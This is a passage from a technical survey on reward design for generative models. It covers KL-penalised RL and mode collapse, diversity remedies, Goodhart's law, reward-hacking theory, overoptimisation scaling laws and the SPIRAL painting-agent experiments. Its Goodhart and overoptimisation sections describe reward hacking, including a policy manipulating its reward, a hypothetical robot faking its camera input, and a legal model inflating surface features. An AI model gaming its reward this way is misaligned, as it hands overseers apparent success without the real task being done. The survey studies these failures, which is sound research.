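*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare any two outputs. The odds of one over the other are their odds in the starting model multiplied by exp(reward gap / β).

If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 whatever the value of β. Two valid outputs that start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 keep their ratio of five to three, and their probabilities approach 62.5% and 37.5% as β approaches zero. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the starting model with the failures removed. So even a weak penalty gives training a definite target mixture. Sinha and colleagues write that their result holds regardless of KL penalties as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding the penalty changes the objective.

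Because the best policy preserves the starting odds, it also preserves any imbalance in them. If the starting model produces one valid output a thousand times as often as another, the best policy does too, and lowering β doesn't change this ratio.

Small differences in reward have a much larger effect:

| Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
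| 0.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | more than 10⁴³ |

Each entry is the factor by which the gap multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring output. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value of β.

A distance reward creates such gaps when one valid image happens to resemble the reference more than another. For example, two equally good sevens get different scores if only one has the reference's slant. Suppose the reward is minus the average squared error per pixel, and the matching slant raises it by 0.01. At β = 0.001, the best policy produces that seven about 22,000 times as often as the other, even if the starting model produced both equally often. If the reward instead sums the errors over a 784-pixel image, the gap is 7.84, and even β = 1 multiplies the odds by about 2,500. Rewarding distance to the nearest acceptable image closes the gaps between valid images, but any imbalance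 in the starting model remains.

Designers sometimes reverse the KL divergence, averaging over the starting model's outputs instead of the policy's, to try to cover more of the possible answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the formula for the best policy but preserves the starting odds between outputs with equal rewards. In their simulations, either direction could produce a varied policy or a narrow one, depending on β and the rewards.

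These formulas describe the best of all possible policies, which a particular network may be unable to represent. Dymetman argues that this is usually the case, and that a small β then pushes training towards a few valid outputs instead of the filtered model. His toy example has five outputs, of which three are valid. One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model's mixture but fails 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second policy has the higher penalised return whenever β is below about 0.064, because its 5-point advantage in validity then outweighs its greater distance from the starting model.

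### Tests and remedies

Sinha and colleagues built a grid task with two equally rewarded destinations, where 35 paths lead to A and only 7 to B. They trained a policy with GRPO, a method that scores each output against others from the same group, and added a bonus for randomness. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would end at A 83% of the time. The trained policy ended there nearly 100% of the time, although it had found both destinations early in training, so insufficient exploration is an unlikely explanation. The result fits the feedback loop, since A had more paths and therefore an early lead.

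Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for an outcome by how often the policy currently produces it. In the 0.5 and 0.3 example, this changes the drift in the log-ratio from 0.04 in favour of the more probable outcome to 0.4 against it. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally rewarded outcomes become equally likely. On the grid, the policy kept reaching A and B at comparable rates.

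The benefit varied in larger tests. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one, while the scaled version covered all four and reduced the error against the ideal distribution about ninefold. In four dimensions, the reduction was under 30%. The researchers also trained a language model on puzzles with a known list of valid answers and measured how many of those answers its samples included. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the scaled version raised this recovery rate from 16% to 44% for proposing cause-and-effect graphs, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing stacks of blocks from a top view, and from 10% to 61% for writing logical expressions. Both sets of figures come from trained models, so they don't show how much variety ordinary training had removed. The gain also depended on the settings. On the cause-and-effect task, the scaled version recovered only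 18% of valid answers when it used groups of four outputs, barely more than ordinary GRPO.

Sinha and colleagues' drug-design results need more caution. On one task, an established method called REINVENT found about one molecule above the reward threshold, while inverse probability scaling found 1,478. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found 5,433. Their version evidently allowed more reward evaluations than the 5,000 in Sinha and colleagues' test, but REINVENT needed only 1,427 evaluations to find its first 100 molecules, so something besides the budget must account for the near-zero score.

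In their clearest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several strengths of KL penalty and several random starts, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The best policy would have kept the original odds, so either 2 was very rare at the start or training went past the optimum. The feedback loop could explain why training went too far.

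Their remedy changes the reward only for outputs that score above a chosen threshold. It picks the good output z that the starting model finds most likely, and gives every other good output y the reward

R(z) + β[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The bracketed term offsets y's lower starting probability. With β = 0.01 and starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a bonus of only about 0.005 for the rarer answer makes the two equally likely in the best policy. Many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

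The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. Models trained on chat prompts with the modified method gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of response, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The average was about 3.9 for two ordinary methods and 4.0 for the untrained model. The standard errors were about 0.25. A measure of how much the responses differed in meaning fell with every method. On two drug-design tasks, the modified method found about 4% more molecules above the lower reward threshold.

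Outcomes such as images rarely repeat exactly, so counting them doesn't work. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each reward by a measure of how many similar outputs the policy has produced in the same group. On a square map with four equal reward peaks, GRPO put all its probability on one peak, while this method put between 23.6% and 25.8% on each. The average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, because the method aims for probabilities proportional to reward everywhere and so also samples the slopes around each peak. The paper also reports more varied pictures when the method was used to train a language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The method still uses a feature distance, but it measures the distance between the system's own outputs, not to a reference.

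None of these remedies corrects a reward that ranks failures above valid variants. If a designer converted the distance d in the ten-pixel task into a positive reward, exp(−d), and sampled images in proportion to it, the blank image would appear 2.7 times as often as any one valid variant. GX-Chen and colleagues' threshold has the same weakness, since a threshold low enough to include the variants also includes the blank image.

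### Counting the solutions that survive

Accuracy can rise while the variety of correct answers falls, so researchers count solutions among the correct outputs only. Let q_c be the share of correct outputs that use solution c. Two common measures of the effective number of solutions are

N₂ = 1 / Σ q_c²  and  N₁ = exp(−Σ q_c log q_c)

N₁ and N₂ both equal k when k solutions are equally common, and 1 when every correct output is the same. They differ when the mixture is uneven. In the earlier example, as the two valid outcomes go from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.78 and 0.21, N₂ falls 20%, from 1.88 to 1.50, while N₁ falls 14%, from 1.94 to 1.67.

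d'Aliberti and colleagues use N₂ and a related score, the chance that two correct outputs use different solutions. Their benchmark has five kinds of problem, including colouring a graph and choosing ingredients that satisfy a list of constraints. For each kind, a program both checks the answer and identifies which solution it is. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning methods and found less variety afterwards in 14 of 15 comparisons. The largest drop was on short Python functions. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with one method it did so for as few as 22.

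Seven commercial and large open models were also tested, and each produced fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts at one set of colouring problems, but eight attempts at the same problem gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings. In several domains, even 512 attempts per problem missed most of the known solutions. These models went through many kinds of training, so we can't tell from these results why their answers concentrate on so few solutions.

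Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured a much smaller loss. They trained two sizes of model on mathematics with six reinforcement learning methods and grouped correct answers by strategy, using an automatic classifier checked against human judgements. By the N₁ measure, the smaller model kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of its effective strategies, and the larger one kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. Every method they could assess somewhat reduced the variety of strategies.

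The two studies may be compatible. Yu and colleagues trained for one pass over 8,000 problems, while d'Aliberti and colleagues made eight passes over 384, which gave any early lead more chances to grow. A strategy is also a broader category than an exact colouring, so a model can lose many particular answers without losing a strategy. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so the small differences they found between methods are uncertain.

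d'Aliberti and colleagues propose storing one correct example of each solution the model finds and practising all the stored solutions equally often. A rare solution then keeps getting updates even if the model has stopped producing it. In a small model, adding this to a recent reinforcement learning method nearly doubled the effective number of solutions relative to an ordinary GRPO variant. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 90%. A version that practised solutions in proportion to how often the model found them kept less variety, so the equal weighting accounts for part of the gain.

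They also compared this with a KL penalty. On average, a penalty strong enough to preserve the same variety reduced accuracy, but it did better on the Python and ingredient problems, where the starting model was already varied. Stored examples can only preserve what the model has found, and a penalty is limited to what the starting model does.

### Training on one written solution

Supervised training can reduce variety, as maximising expected return can. It teaches a model to make a given answer more probable, with no trial and error. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised training on one reference solution per problem, using competition mathematics.

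| Model | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| Supervised, one reference | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |

Answer entropy, which measures how widely the final answers are spread, fell furthest with supervised training. It includes wrong answers, so some of the fall from 2.45 reflects better accuracy. But accuracy can't explain much of the gap between the two trained models, because their scores on one attempt differed by only 1.1 points. The gains from extra attempts also suggest that supervised training narrowed the answers more. Going from one attempt to 100 added 10.4 points after GRPO but only 3.6 after supervised training.

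The supervised objective has a similar problem to distance rewards, because it gives credit for one written reference solution and none for a different correct one. According to Khan and colleagues, when the model begins to favour another correct solution, training pulls it back towards the reference.

Supervised training can preserve several valid outcomes if the same prompt appears with many different references. The best policy under this objective then produces each reference in proportion to how often it appears, unlike the best policy under squared distance, which outputs their average. Khan and colleagues tested a related change by mixing the reference with answers from earlier versions of the model. Accuracy on one attempt was 62.8%, close to ordinary supervised training, but the model solved 74.0% of problems within 100 attempts, and its answer entropy was 1.28. The mixture also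 trained the model on its own outputs, so the gain may not come entirely from having more than one target. Still, the result suggests that relying on a single reference causes much of the loss of diversity.

### When one answer is enough

Losing a valid solution matters only if somebody would have used it. A user who asks for one correct proof may not care that the model would give everyone else the same one. Yu and colleagues use the term "harmful collapse" only when the loss of solutions comes with poorer results over many attempts or on unfamiliar problems. Overall randomness can fall simply because the model makes fewer mistakes or has stopped rewording the same argument. One of their methods reduced randomness nearly to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems, about the same as with GRPO.

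After training with that method, the model solved 89.6% of the problems within 64 attempts, down from 94.8% before training. Across the methods, models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, although this pattern is based on only five or six methods at each model size.

A model's preferred answer can also become unavailable after training. d'Aliberti and colleagues generated eight answers to a problem, then removed one of the options, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with stored solutions were more likely to have a valid answer left among the eight. A robot that always puts the cup in one place on the tray has the same problem if somebody has already put a plate there.

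## Theory: when optimising the distance helps and when it harms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, acknowledge that people now use the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning is unclear. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal, and distinguish four ways this can happen. All four can affect a distance to a reference, though not equally.

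Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on a measure that equals the goal plus noise. Suppose a designer collects a hundred drawings of sevens and keeps the one nearest the reference. Neat drawing brings a seven closer, but so does happening to share the reference's slant, so the winner is probably less neat than its score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the effect when the goal and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings an expected gain in the goal of

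Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

When the goal and the noise have equal variances, on average half of each point gained in reward is a real improvement in the goal. More selection therefore still improves the goal, so this kind of noise can't make optimisation harmful by itself.

Optimising can do harm when the noise is occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the two become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases, from benign, where optimising stays useful, through weak, where it becomes useless, to strong, where it does damage. A distance reward has some protection because it can't rise above zero, so no output can win through an unlimited error in its favour.

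In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens this to extrapolation and warns that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. The total-brightness reward reliably picks out valid rows while every pixel is black or white, but fails once the system can use grey. Feature distances share this weakness. Pixel distance to a fixed reference is less affected because only the reference itself gets the top score, and the designer has already approved that image.

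Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes test scores, which doesn't improve learning. Similarly, a robot could hold a print of the reference photograph in front of its camera and get nearly full reward with no cup in the room. A drawing program has fewer ways to do this because the scored image is also the product.

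Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. If the designer pays people more for sevens that are closer to the reference, a contributor who discovers the rule can trace the reference, and closeness no longer indicates skill. Gao and colleagues also use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its reward. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this but considered it plausible for later ones.

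### When one reward can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when increasing a proxy reward can lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. Rewarding the robot equally for the attic and bedroom, and not for the kitchen, is safe because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the robot's reward while lowering the owner's. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable because it earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

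That example assumes the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. When policies can randomise, the requirements become much stricter. Theorem 1 covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It shows that two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case. Limiting the policies to those that score almost as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem applies to any set of policies with nonzero volume, however small.

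A policy's expected return is a weighted average of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state. In the space of these frequencies, policies with equal return lie on parallel planes. If the planes for one reward aren't parallel to the planes for another, any policy that isn't at the edge of the achievable set can be changed in a way that raises one return and lowers the other.

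Even the distance to the nearest acceptable image fails this test. In the ten-pixel task it gives 0 to a valid image, −1 to the blank and −9 to a row of ten white pixels, so no failure scores above a success. But a policy that produces a valid image half the time and the all-white row otherwise has an average reward of −4.5, while a policy that always produces the blank gets −1. Switching to the always-blank policy therefore raises the average reward but cuts the success rate from 50% to zero.

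For a yes-or-no goal, Theorem 1 implies that an unhackable reward must give every valid image the same score and every failure the same lower score. Such a reward can't grade near misses, which was a main reason for using a distance.

If each policy always outputs a single image, the nearest-image reward becomes unhackable, but the distance to one reference remains hackable because it still ranks the blank image above nine valid ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but a particular distance may not be such a proxy. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition counts any misranked pair of policies, including pairs that training would almost never encounter.

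### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible sets of frequencies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards differ.

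Steepest ascent, an idealised version of training, moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then follows that face. If the angle is below 90° and the starting policy is inside the shape, meaning that the policy sometimes tries every action, the true return must rise until the path reaches the face. After that, it may keep rising or begin to fall.

The ten-pixel task with pixel 3 broken is a small example. Suppose the policy can produce only the blank, one valid variant, and a scribble with all nine working pixels white. Their rewards are −1, −2 and −10. The angle between this reward and the yes-or-no goal is about 66°. If the policy starts out equally likely to produce each image, training first moves probability from the scribble to the other two, and the success rate rises from 33% to 47%. Once the policy stops producing the scribble, it can raise its reward only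 by replacing the variant with the blank, so the success rate falls to zero.

The proposed remedy is to stop early. At each step, the designer measures how much proxy return the policy gains per unit of distance moved through the shape. Training stops before the first step on which this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate, where θ is an upper bound on the angle. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but Corollary 1 has it right.) With θ set to 66° in the example, training stops when the scribble disappears. The best success rate on that path is 47%, though always producing the variant would give 100%.

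Corollary 1 shows that the rule picks the best stopping point for the worst true reward consistent with θ, provided the rate of gain keeps falling during training. This condition holds for steepest ascent, and Karwowski and colleagues expect it to hold approximately for most methods. They state the underlying theorem for angles up to 180°, but the formula works only up to 90°. Above 90°, even a step straight in the proxy's direction can lower the true return, but sin θ shrinks as the angle grows, so the rule becomes more permissive.

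They tested these ideas in small simulated worlds, making proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so we can't use it to estimate how often real training has this problem. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a correct bound on the angle, which is hard to get without some way of measuring the true reward.

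### A reachable reference and an uncertain one

Now suppose pixel 3 works, so the policy can copy the reference. It starts out equally likely to produce the copy, the blank and each of the nine variants, and succeeds 91% of the time. Steepest ascent first moves probability from the variants to the copy and the blank, which lowers the success rate to 67%. Then the copy replaces the blank, and the success rate rises to 100%. The angle between the reward and the goal is about 112°, so by that measure the reward is a worse proxy than the one in the broken-pixel example, even though full optimisation gives the right answer here.

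The dip doesn't depend on that training method. With a KL penalty, the best policy's success rate falls to 86% when β is about 0.9, then climbs towards 100% as the penalty weakens further. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, also produces a dip. The table gives the chance that the chosen image is valid in three versions of the task. In the third version, the score is the average over all ten possible references, because the policy has no information about which one the designer will draw.

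| Starting images, at equal odds | One draw | Best of 7 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reachable: copy, blank, nine variants | 91% | 73% | 99% |
| Pixel 3 broken: blank, nine variants | 90% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Reference hidden: grey row, blank, ten valid images | 83% | 28% | 0.01% |

When the reference is reachable, choosing from a moderate number of images, such as seven, does worst, because they often include the blank image but not the copy of the reference. When the reference is hidden, the grey average scores highest, so drawing more images only makes failure more likely. The broken-pixel task ends almost as badly, even though there is no uncertainty about its reference.

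A distance reward can be wrong at intermediate values and right at its maximum, but whether a designer sees the dip depends on the starting policy. If the policy starts by producing random rows of black and white pixels, only 1% of its images are valid. Choosing the best of 100 samples raises this to 16%, and the best of 1,000 raises it to 62%, with no dip. Weak optimisation does harm in the table because the policy there already produced many good variants, some of which are lost. A designer who uses a distance to refine a capable model therefore has more reason to worry about the dip than one who trains a poor model from scratch.

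"Reachable" must also mean that training will find the reference. If the reward is nearly flat or training stalls at a mediocre output, more training helps in principle, but the designer may run out of time or money first.

An uncertain reference doesn't always make optimisation harmful either. With the eight-pixel bar that could start in any of three positions, the best output under absolute distance was a valid bar. The outcome at full optimisation depends on whether the highest-scoring output the system can produce is acceptable. Under pixel distance, a fixed, valid reference that the system can reproduce guarantees that it is, but under a feature distance an unacceptable image may tie with the reference.

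### Rewards that nobody has checked at the top

A reward model is a network that learns to score outputs, usually from people's choices between pairs of them. Nobody knows in advance which output it will score highest, or whether that output will be good. With a distance reward, the highest-scoring output is the reference itself, which the designer can look at.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system optimises such a model. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. Its choices between pairs of answers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,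 the gold score R followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method, and β here is not the strength of a KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at half the distance at which it would return to its starting value. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 37% of that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

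Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it halted the policy sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

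Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. One response is to keep collecting comparisons and retraining the proxy. They calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would raise the final score by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. They didn't test the prediction, but it is one argument for letting the reward change during training.

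The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model is a network, so the experiment can't measure how the gold model's scores differ from what people want. Later work has nevertheless found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape remains uncertain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats the divergence as a structural problem of training on proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues as the closest experimental precedent for its theory, and notes that they found no explicit law for the effect of more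 preference data.

Not all recent training runs show a peak in true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was rewarded for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The policy increased the surface features until its answers reached the length limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines overoptimisation as a stage where a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. This run doesn't fit that definition and looks more like weak Goodhart, since a great deal of optimisation produced almost no true reward.

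### What calling it "Goodhart" explains

In the ten-pixel task, the average squared distance from the reference is 5 across all 1,024 possible rows of black and white pixels, but 1.8 across valid rows. Selecting for closeness therefore helps at first. Keeping only rows within a squared distance of 2 raises the valid share from 1% to 18%. Tightening the limit to 1 cuts the share to 9%, and tightening it to zero leaves only the copy of the reference, which is valid. The drop from 18% to 9% is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because stronger selection weakens a relationship that used to hold.

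The label obscures the fact that the blank image outranks nine valid ones before any optimisation. The designer wrote a formula for resembling one image when the goal was to produce any image in the set. Optimisation doesn't create this error, though it can make the consequences worse or, in the reachable case, eventually remove the failures.

Training can also go wrong when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. A robot that always trained with the tray on the left might learn to put cups on the left rather than on the tray, and a correct yes-or-no reward would not reveal the mistake during training.

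These problems need different remedies. Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far a policy moves, which can help when a reward is reliable near the starting point but unreliable further away. Neither changes how a distance ranks the blank against the valid variants. If the reference is reachable, stopping early could leave the policy at the bottom of the dip. The designer would then have done better not to train the policy, to train it to the end, or to correct the measure first.

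## Experiments: agents rewarded by pixel distance

When the target image is the only acceptable outcome and the agent can see it, the correct output is the one that minimizes pixel distance. Training on that distance may still fail to find this output, as it did in the 2018 experiments with the drawing agent SPIRAL. Ganin and colleagues trained SPIRAL to copy target images under two rewards, a fixed L2 distance and a discriminator's score. The agents trained on the discriminator's score ended up closer to their targets in L2 distance than the agents trained on L2 distance itself.

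### Copying a target the agent can see

SPIRAL builds an image in 20 steps, taking the target and the unfinished image as input at each step. In the painting tasks, a command sets the path, thickness, pressure and colour of a brush stroke, or moves the brush without painting. In the 3D task, a command adds a simple solid to a scene, changes the last one added, or does nothing. The agent receives a reward only after the last step. For the discriminator version, a network learns to distinguish the target paired with a copy of itself from the target paired with the agent's attempt. The agent gets a higher reward when the network rates its attempt as more like a copy.

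| Images | Trained on L2 distance | Trained on the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | Slower, with a higher final L2 error; failed without extra rewards | Accurate copies |
| 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot) | Never worked | Convincing copies, including of unfamiliar line drawings |
| Over 200,000 celebrity photographs (CelebA) | Beat random strokes, then got stuck | Blurry, with the right layout and colours |
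| 50,000 generated scenes of up to five solids | Did not solve the task | Near-perfect copies of new scenes |

The L2 agents failed to reduce the distance, so the experiment is evidence that L2 guided the search badly. If they had reached a low distance with bad pictures, that would have shown that the distance was a poor statement of the goal. The experiment doesn't test how L2 treats valid variants, because none of the targets had any.

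The search is probably hard because a stroke can be nearly right and still lower the reward. In a black-and-white drawing, a stroke that inks k blank pixels, of which o belong to the target, changes the squared distance by k − 2o, so it helps only if more than half its ink lands on the target. A stroke of the right shape that misses by its own width scores worse than no stroke, and thin characters leave little room for error. An agent that starts with random strokes may therefore improve fastest by painting less. Ganin and colleagues did add a penalty for leaving the canvas blank when they trained an agent to draw digits without a target, but they don't identify which of the extra rewards the L2 agents needed on digits.

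The 3D task is also far too large for blind search. Each command has about 590,000 possible settings for an object, so there are more than 10¹¹⁵ possible sequences of 20 commands. Ganin and colleagues tried a standard random search on 100 of these scenes, changing one object at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule based on squared pixel distance. The search had not solved the task after thousands of evaluations per image, so pixel distance was not enough to guide it. They did not run the same search with the discriminator's score, so the test doesn't show whether a learned score would have helped more.

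### Two rewards with the same best output

The appendix to the SPIRAL paper explains how a discriminator and a distance can share an optimum. Let D(x) be the discriminator's score for image x, and g the target. Training tries to make the gap between the target's score and the average score of the agent's images as wide as possible:

D(g) − E[D(x)]

There is one constraint, which is that the scores of two images may not differ by more than the Euclidean distance between the images. The gap therefore can't exceed E‖x − g‖, the agent's average distance from the target. The score D(x) = −‖x − g‖ gives the target 0 and reaches that limit exactly, so minus the Euclidean distance is an optimal discriminator. (The appendix leaves out the minus sign, but the paper's convention of giving better images higher scores requires it.)

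Other scores reach the same limit. If the agent always draws one image x₀, the gap depends only on the scores of x₀ and g, so a score that rises steadily in the direction from x₀ to g works as well as the distance. Unlike the distance, this score can give different values to images that are equally far from g, and Ganin and colleagues suggest that this difference could guide the search in a more promising direction.

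The example proves that a discriminator need not behave like L2, but it doesn't show that a discriminator would favor images closer in meaning. Suppose an image is as far from g as x₀ is, but shifted a small amount s sideways. If d is the distance from x₀ to g, the alternative score gives the shifted image an advantage of about s²/2d, whatever the sideways direction. A change that makes a face more like the target face therefore gets the same advantage as an equally large one that adds noise. Any preference for images closer in meaning has to come from the way a real network learns.

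A toy test by Ganin and colleagues gives some support for that. They made images of a single solid circle in every possible position and chose one as the target. L2 distance is flat wherever the two circles don't overlap. A discriminator, which is a network trained to judge whether two images match, also had its best score at the target position, but its score sloped towards that position from further away. The training labels can't have supplied this slope, because they record only whether two images match, not how close they are. A discriminator that learned the labels perfectly would give the exact-match reward, which is flatter than L2. The slope presumably comes from the discriminator generalising smoothly before it has fully learned the task, and Ganin and colleagues note that they don't train it to convergence.

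Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, warn that SPIRAL's discriminator could do its job perfectly by checking whether two images are identical pixel for pixel, which would give the agent little to learn from. They instead show the discriminator one half of the target together with the opposite half of either the target or the agent's picture. The discriminator can't compare the two pictures directly, so it has to judge whether the halves belong together. Any half that plausibly completes the face can score well, so the target is no longer the only picture with a top score, although the agent still sees it. The agent's copies matched the general look of the targets and seemed to capture their smiles.

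### Keeping a fixed reward and improving the search

If poor guidance is the problem, an agent with more help should manage with L2. *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Heng and Zhou, 2019) describes a painting agent that was rewarded at every step for its improvement since the previous one. The agent also learned through a neural network that imitated the brush, which let it calculate how changing a stroke would alter the canvas. With 200 strokes, the version trained on L2 did paint faces. In the paper's tests, learning through the network reduced the final distance twentyfold compared with the original version of the same learning algorithm.

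On new photographs, agents trained on a discriminator's score still reached a lower L2 distance than agents trained on L2, and their paintings had richer textures. Huang and colleagues conclude that the discriminator is a better measure of the difference between a painting and a photograph. But their numerical comparison measured L2 distance, so it supports only the narrower claim that the discriminator is a better reward to train on. *Stroke-based Neural Painting and Stylization with Dynamically Predicted Painting Region* (2023) describes a similar weakness in a painting network trained only on pixel loss, which tended to repeat similar coarse strokes and miss details. The paper adds a discriminator that penalises the repetition.

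Stepwise L2 is a poor reward partly because good painting sometimes increases the distance for a while. Mellor and colleagues plotted the L2 distance during several portraits by an agent trained on a discriminator, and found that the agent often made strokes that moved the canvas further from the target. An agent trained to maximize the immediate fall in L2 would avoid those strokes. But they also trained good agents to maximize only the immediate gain in the discriminator's score, so on average that score must improve fairly steadily during a painting.

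The timing of the reward also matters when it comes from a discriminator. When Mellor and colleagues gave that reward only at the end of a long episode, agents did nothing meaningful until roughly the last 15 to 60 steps. Rewarding each improvement let them use up to 1,000 steps. SPIRAL's difficulty with L2 may also come partly from its single reward at the end, which made the search harder for every agent in the experiment.

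Zhou, Li and Póczos (2020), in *Unsupervised Program Synthesis for Images By Sampling Without Replacement*, kept the reward formula fixed and changed the search. Their system writes a short program that combines circles, squares and other shapes to reproduce a target image. The basic reinforcement learning method never got beyond the lowest reward. It began to work after they restricted the system to grammatically valid programs, rewarded randomness, and stopped it from sampling the same program twice in a batch. With these changes, it found meaningful programs in search spaces of up to 3.8 × 10²⁸ possibilities.

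Zhou and colleagues used a distance that, unlike L2, gives a misplaced circle a better score as it approaches the right place, even before it overlaps the target circle. For each pixel of a shape in one image, it measures how far away the nearest shape pixel in the other image is, then averages the results in both directions. Most raw scores fell between 0.9 and 1, so they raised the scores to the 20th power, which turns 0.9 into 0.12 and 0.99 into 0.82. They then added a term for overlapping pixels.

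This task also has many acceptable answers, but of a kind that image distance handles well. Several programs can draw the same picture, and they all earn the same reward because the distance depends only on the picture. Supervised training on one reference program would penalise the others. A single target image is therefore a good reference when the designer cares about the picture but not the code behind it.

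### Many pictures for one instruction

*Generating Diverse Programs with Instruction Conditioned Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Agrawal, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018), the successor to SPIRAL, gives the agent an instruction instead of a target image. Many images can satisfy an instruction such as "Draw zero" or "There is a small sphere", but each training example pairs the instruction with only one. The L2 reward requires the agent to come close to that image without seeing it, which is the hidden-reference problem from the theory.

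The discriminator receives the instruction and an image. One network turns the text into a list of numbers, another does the same for regions of the image, and further layers combine the two into a single score. The discriminator learns to score example images higher than the agent's images for the same instruction. A small red sphere can get a high score even if the example paired with the instruction showed a blue one, because the discriminator never compares the agent's image with a particular example.

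| Measure | L2 distance | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: Inception Score (higher is better) | 1.22 | 1.39 |
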